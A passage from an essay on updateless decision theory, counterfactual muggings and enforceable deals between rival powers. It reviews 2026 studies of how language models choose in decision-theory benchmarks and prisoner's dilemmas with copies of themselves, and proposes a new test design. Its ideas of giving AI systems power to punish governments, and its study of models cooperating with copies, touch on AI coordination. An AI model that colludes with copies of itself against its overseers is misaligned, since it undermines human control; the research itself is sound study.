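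Lopsided stakes give a party only limited influence in these deals. In another of Forethought's examples, Ava thinks resources will do 100 times as much good if a certain moral view is correct, which has a probability of 10%. In a large market, she can sell her claims to resources in the case where the view is wrong and buy more in the case where it is correct. At fair odds, this multiplies her expected impact by about 9.2. Even if she thought resources would do a trillion times as much good, trading could multiply her impact by at most 10. If her only trading partner were as rich as she is, she could at most roughly double it.

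### The winner's temptation

When the race is over, the winning country is in the same position as someone in a counterfactual mugging who has seen the coin land tails. Sharing would mean giving up 5,000 units for no further gain, though the country welcomed the agreement beforehand. An updateless winner would share anyway. An updateful one would share only if forced to, and sanctions and a bad reputation put little pressure on a country that can take nearly everything.

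The countries might therefore try to prevent anyone from winning outright. Forethought suggests that they could grow in step and retaliate against small violations, so that each always needs the other to keep cooperating. This would work only if each could see what the other had, no single violation could be decisive, and both cared enough about the future. Arms control treaties used satellites and inspections to let each side see what the other had, but a country might be able to build up advanced AI in secret.

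Each country could also give an AI system the power to punish its own government for breaking the deal. The other country would have to verify that the system would do this. Alternatively, the countries could build a joint military force controlled by AI systems that enforce the terms. Forethought is unsure whether any of this would work, but is more hopeful than not.

The heads of two rival AI projects could face a similar problem. In one proposal, both slow down for safety, and whoever wins gives weight to the loser's values if AI verifies that the loser would have done the same. This is close to a counterfactual mugging in which the winner is asked to give something up. A critic doubted that either head could commit to this before winning, because the winner would have no incentive to share, even if they had told themselves they would.

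If an agreement is easy to enforce, people may be held to terms they regret once they understand them better. Forethought gives the example of Russia in the 1990s, where the government gave every citizen a voucher for a share of the national wealth. Most people did not know what the vouchers were worth and quickly sold them for trivial sums.

Forethought suggests that a later AI model could cancel a deal if one side had seriously misjudged it given what was knowable at the time, but not just because that side had lost. Open-minded updatelessness makes the same distinction between a bad prior and bad luck. Forethought also suggests forbidding anyone to stake more than, say, 10% of their eventual claim on future resources. This direct limit on the stakes would protect people from both kinds of loss. It would also rule out the equal split between the two countries, in which each stakes about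 half of what it would have if it won.

### What language models say about decision theory

Whether AI systems would keep such commitments depends partly on how they make decisions, which researchers have begun to test in large language models, the systems behind chatbots. Most of the tests contrast causal decision theory (CDT) with evidential decision theory (EDT). An agent following CDT considers only what its choice will cause. An agent following EDT also considers what the choice reveals about the world, such as what a copy of the agent is likely to do.

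Redwood Research's DTBench has 537 multiple-choice questions about decisions in which one agent's choice reveals how agents similar to it behave. According to Epoch AI, 407 of the questions have objectively correct answers, and random guessing would score 40% on them. *Introducing the Conceptual Reasoning Index* (Cooper, Oesterheld et al., 2026) reports that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 answered 98% of these 407 correctly. On the other 130, which are about what the model itself would do or recommend, more capable models tend to favour evidential decision theory over causal decision theory.

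We can infer little about counterfactual muggings from that preference. An agent that follows EDT and updates on what it sees will refuse to pay Omega, as other updateful agents do. EDT and updateless theories disagree on only a few of the benchmark's questions, including some about counterfactual muggings. The developers have said they may extend the benchmark to measure updatelessness separately.

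*Kimi likes causal decision theory more after RL in twin prisoner's dilemmas* (2026) asked models directly which decision theory is correct. Claude Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol each chose functional decision theory, a close relative of UDT, 100 times out of 100. An agent that followed this theory would pay Omega, but a model that endorses it in conversation may not act on it when the payment is large.

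The main experiment shows that training can change these attitudes. The researchers repeatedly had Kimi K2.6, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, choose, in effect, whether to give up one point so that a copy of itself would get two. Each copy gains one point overall if both do this, and gets nothing if neither does.

The model answered each version of the question 16 times. The researchers scored each answer by its average result against the other 15, then reinforced those that scored above the group's average. If eight answers cooperate and eight defect, each cooperator scores about −0.07 and each defector about 1.07. Training therefore rewards defection, even though the model would do better if it always cooperated.

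After 70 rounds of this training, Kimi was 3.4 times as likely to call CDT the correct theory. On DTBench's attitude questions, 24 answers changed from agreeing only with EDT to agreeing only with CDT, and two changed the other way. The researchers chose a simple setting to make the effect easy to see, and they think it very unlikely that companies train models on exactly this game. But a similar effect could discourage a model from paying Omega. Training that scored each answer after tails only by the money the model had left would reward refusing to pay.

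### How models respond to similarity and stakes

Kundu, Tewolde and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?*, tested nine models in a prisoner's dilemma and told them how similar the other player was, from 0% to 100%. They collected ten answers for each setting. When told nothing about similarity, eight of the nine defected almost every time.

Six models always defected at 0% similarity and always cooperated at 100%, reaching full cooperation somewhere between 60% and 80%. GPT 5.4 mini defected at every level. Claude Haiku 4.5 cooperated 70% of the time at 80% similarity but never at 100%.

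To explain these results, Kundu and colleagues treat similarity as the probability b that the other player will change its choice along with you. Suppose you can pay c to give the other player B, and you both start out planning to defect. Switching to cooperation gains you

b × B − c,

so it is worthwhile if b is greater than c/B. In Kimi's game, the threshold is ½. At Nesov's ratio of 100 to 1, it would be 1%, however large the amounts.

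Kundu and colleagues did change the payoffs, and found that the models mostly responded as this account predicts, especially when they reasoned for longer. The models' reasoning suggests that they cooperated largely because they expected to gain from it, and they rarely expressed concern for both players' total welfare. The self who pays Omega cannot expect any gain, so a model that cooperates with its copies might still refuse to pay.

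In *How Does AI Distribute the Pie?*, Araujo and Uhlig (2026) varied the stakes in the Ultimatum Game, where one player proposes how to divide a sum of money and both get nothing if the other rejects the proposal. They also told AI models whether the opponent was a person or an AI. The models behaved differently from one another, but their choices were predictable from the stakes and the type of player.

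*How Does AI Distribute the Pie?* (2026), a Becker Friedman Institute research brief on the study, describes three patterns. Some models kept as much as they could and accepted tiny offers, which is the optimal strategy in simple game theory. Others rejected low offers, as people often do, and some gave away well over half.

Polachek, Romano and Tonguc (2026), in *Strategic Reasoning and Sensitivity to Stakes in the Dictator and Ultimatum Games*, used an existing high-stakes design to test ten models in the ultimatum game and in the dictator game, where the other player cannot refuse. They too found large differences between models, and only five behaved strategically. Both studies show that varying the stakes is practical, but the proposer in these games gives money to another player who exists, and in the ultimatum game may do so only to avoid a rejection.

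A model's single answer about very large sums may also be a poor guide to how it treats risk. In the St. Petersburg game, a coin is tossed until it lands heads, and the prize doubles with every toss. The expected prize is infinite, yet people will pay only a modest amount to play. Huang, Chen and colleagues (2026) found in *Probing Outcome-Level Resemblance and Mechanism-Level Alignment in LLM Risk Decisions* that a model may bid a similarly modest amount in the original game, then change its approach when further questions probe its reasoning. It may have copied a familiar human answer without sharing the attitude to risk behind it.

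Nobody appears to have published a test that varies the stakes in a counterfactual mugging and measures what language models choose. In a simple version, a researcher would tell a model that it has $500, that the coin has landed tails, and that if the coin had landed heads, Omega would have given it 100 times whatever it would pay on tails. An updateful agent that cares only about its own branch would pay nothing. An updateless one would pay all $500 if its utility were linear in money, or the Kelly bet of $247.50 if it were logarithmic.

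Repeating the question with $500,000 would show whether the share changes when all the amounts grow together. Changing only the model's wealth, while keeping Omega's offer the same, would show whether its choice depends on the cost relative to that wealth. The researchers could also ask some models to choose before the toss. If a model promised a large payment before the toss but refused to make it after tails, its limit would come from updating on the result. If it set the same limit at both times, the limit would be part of its preferred policy.
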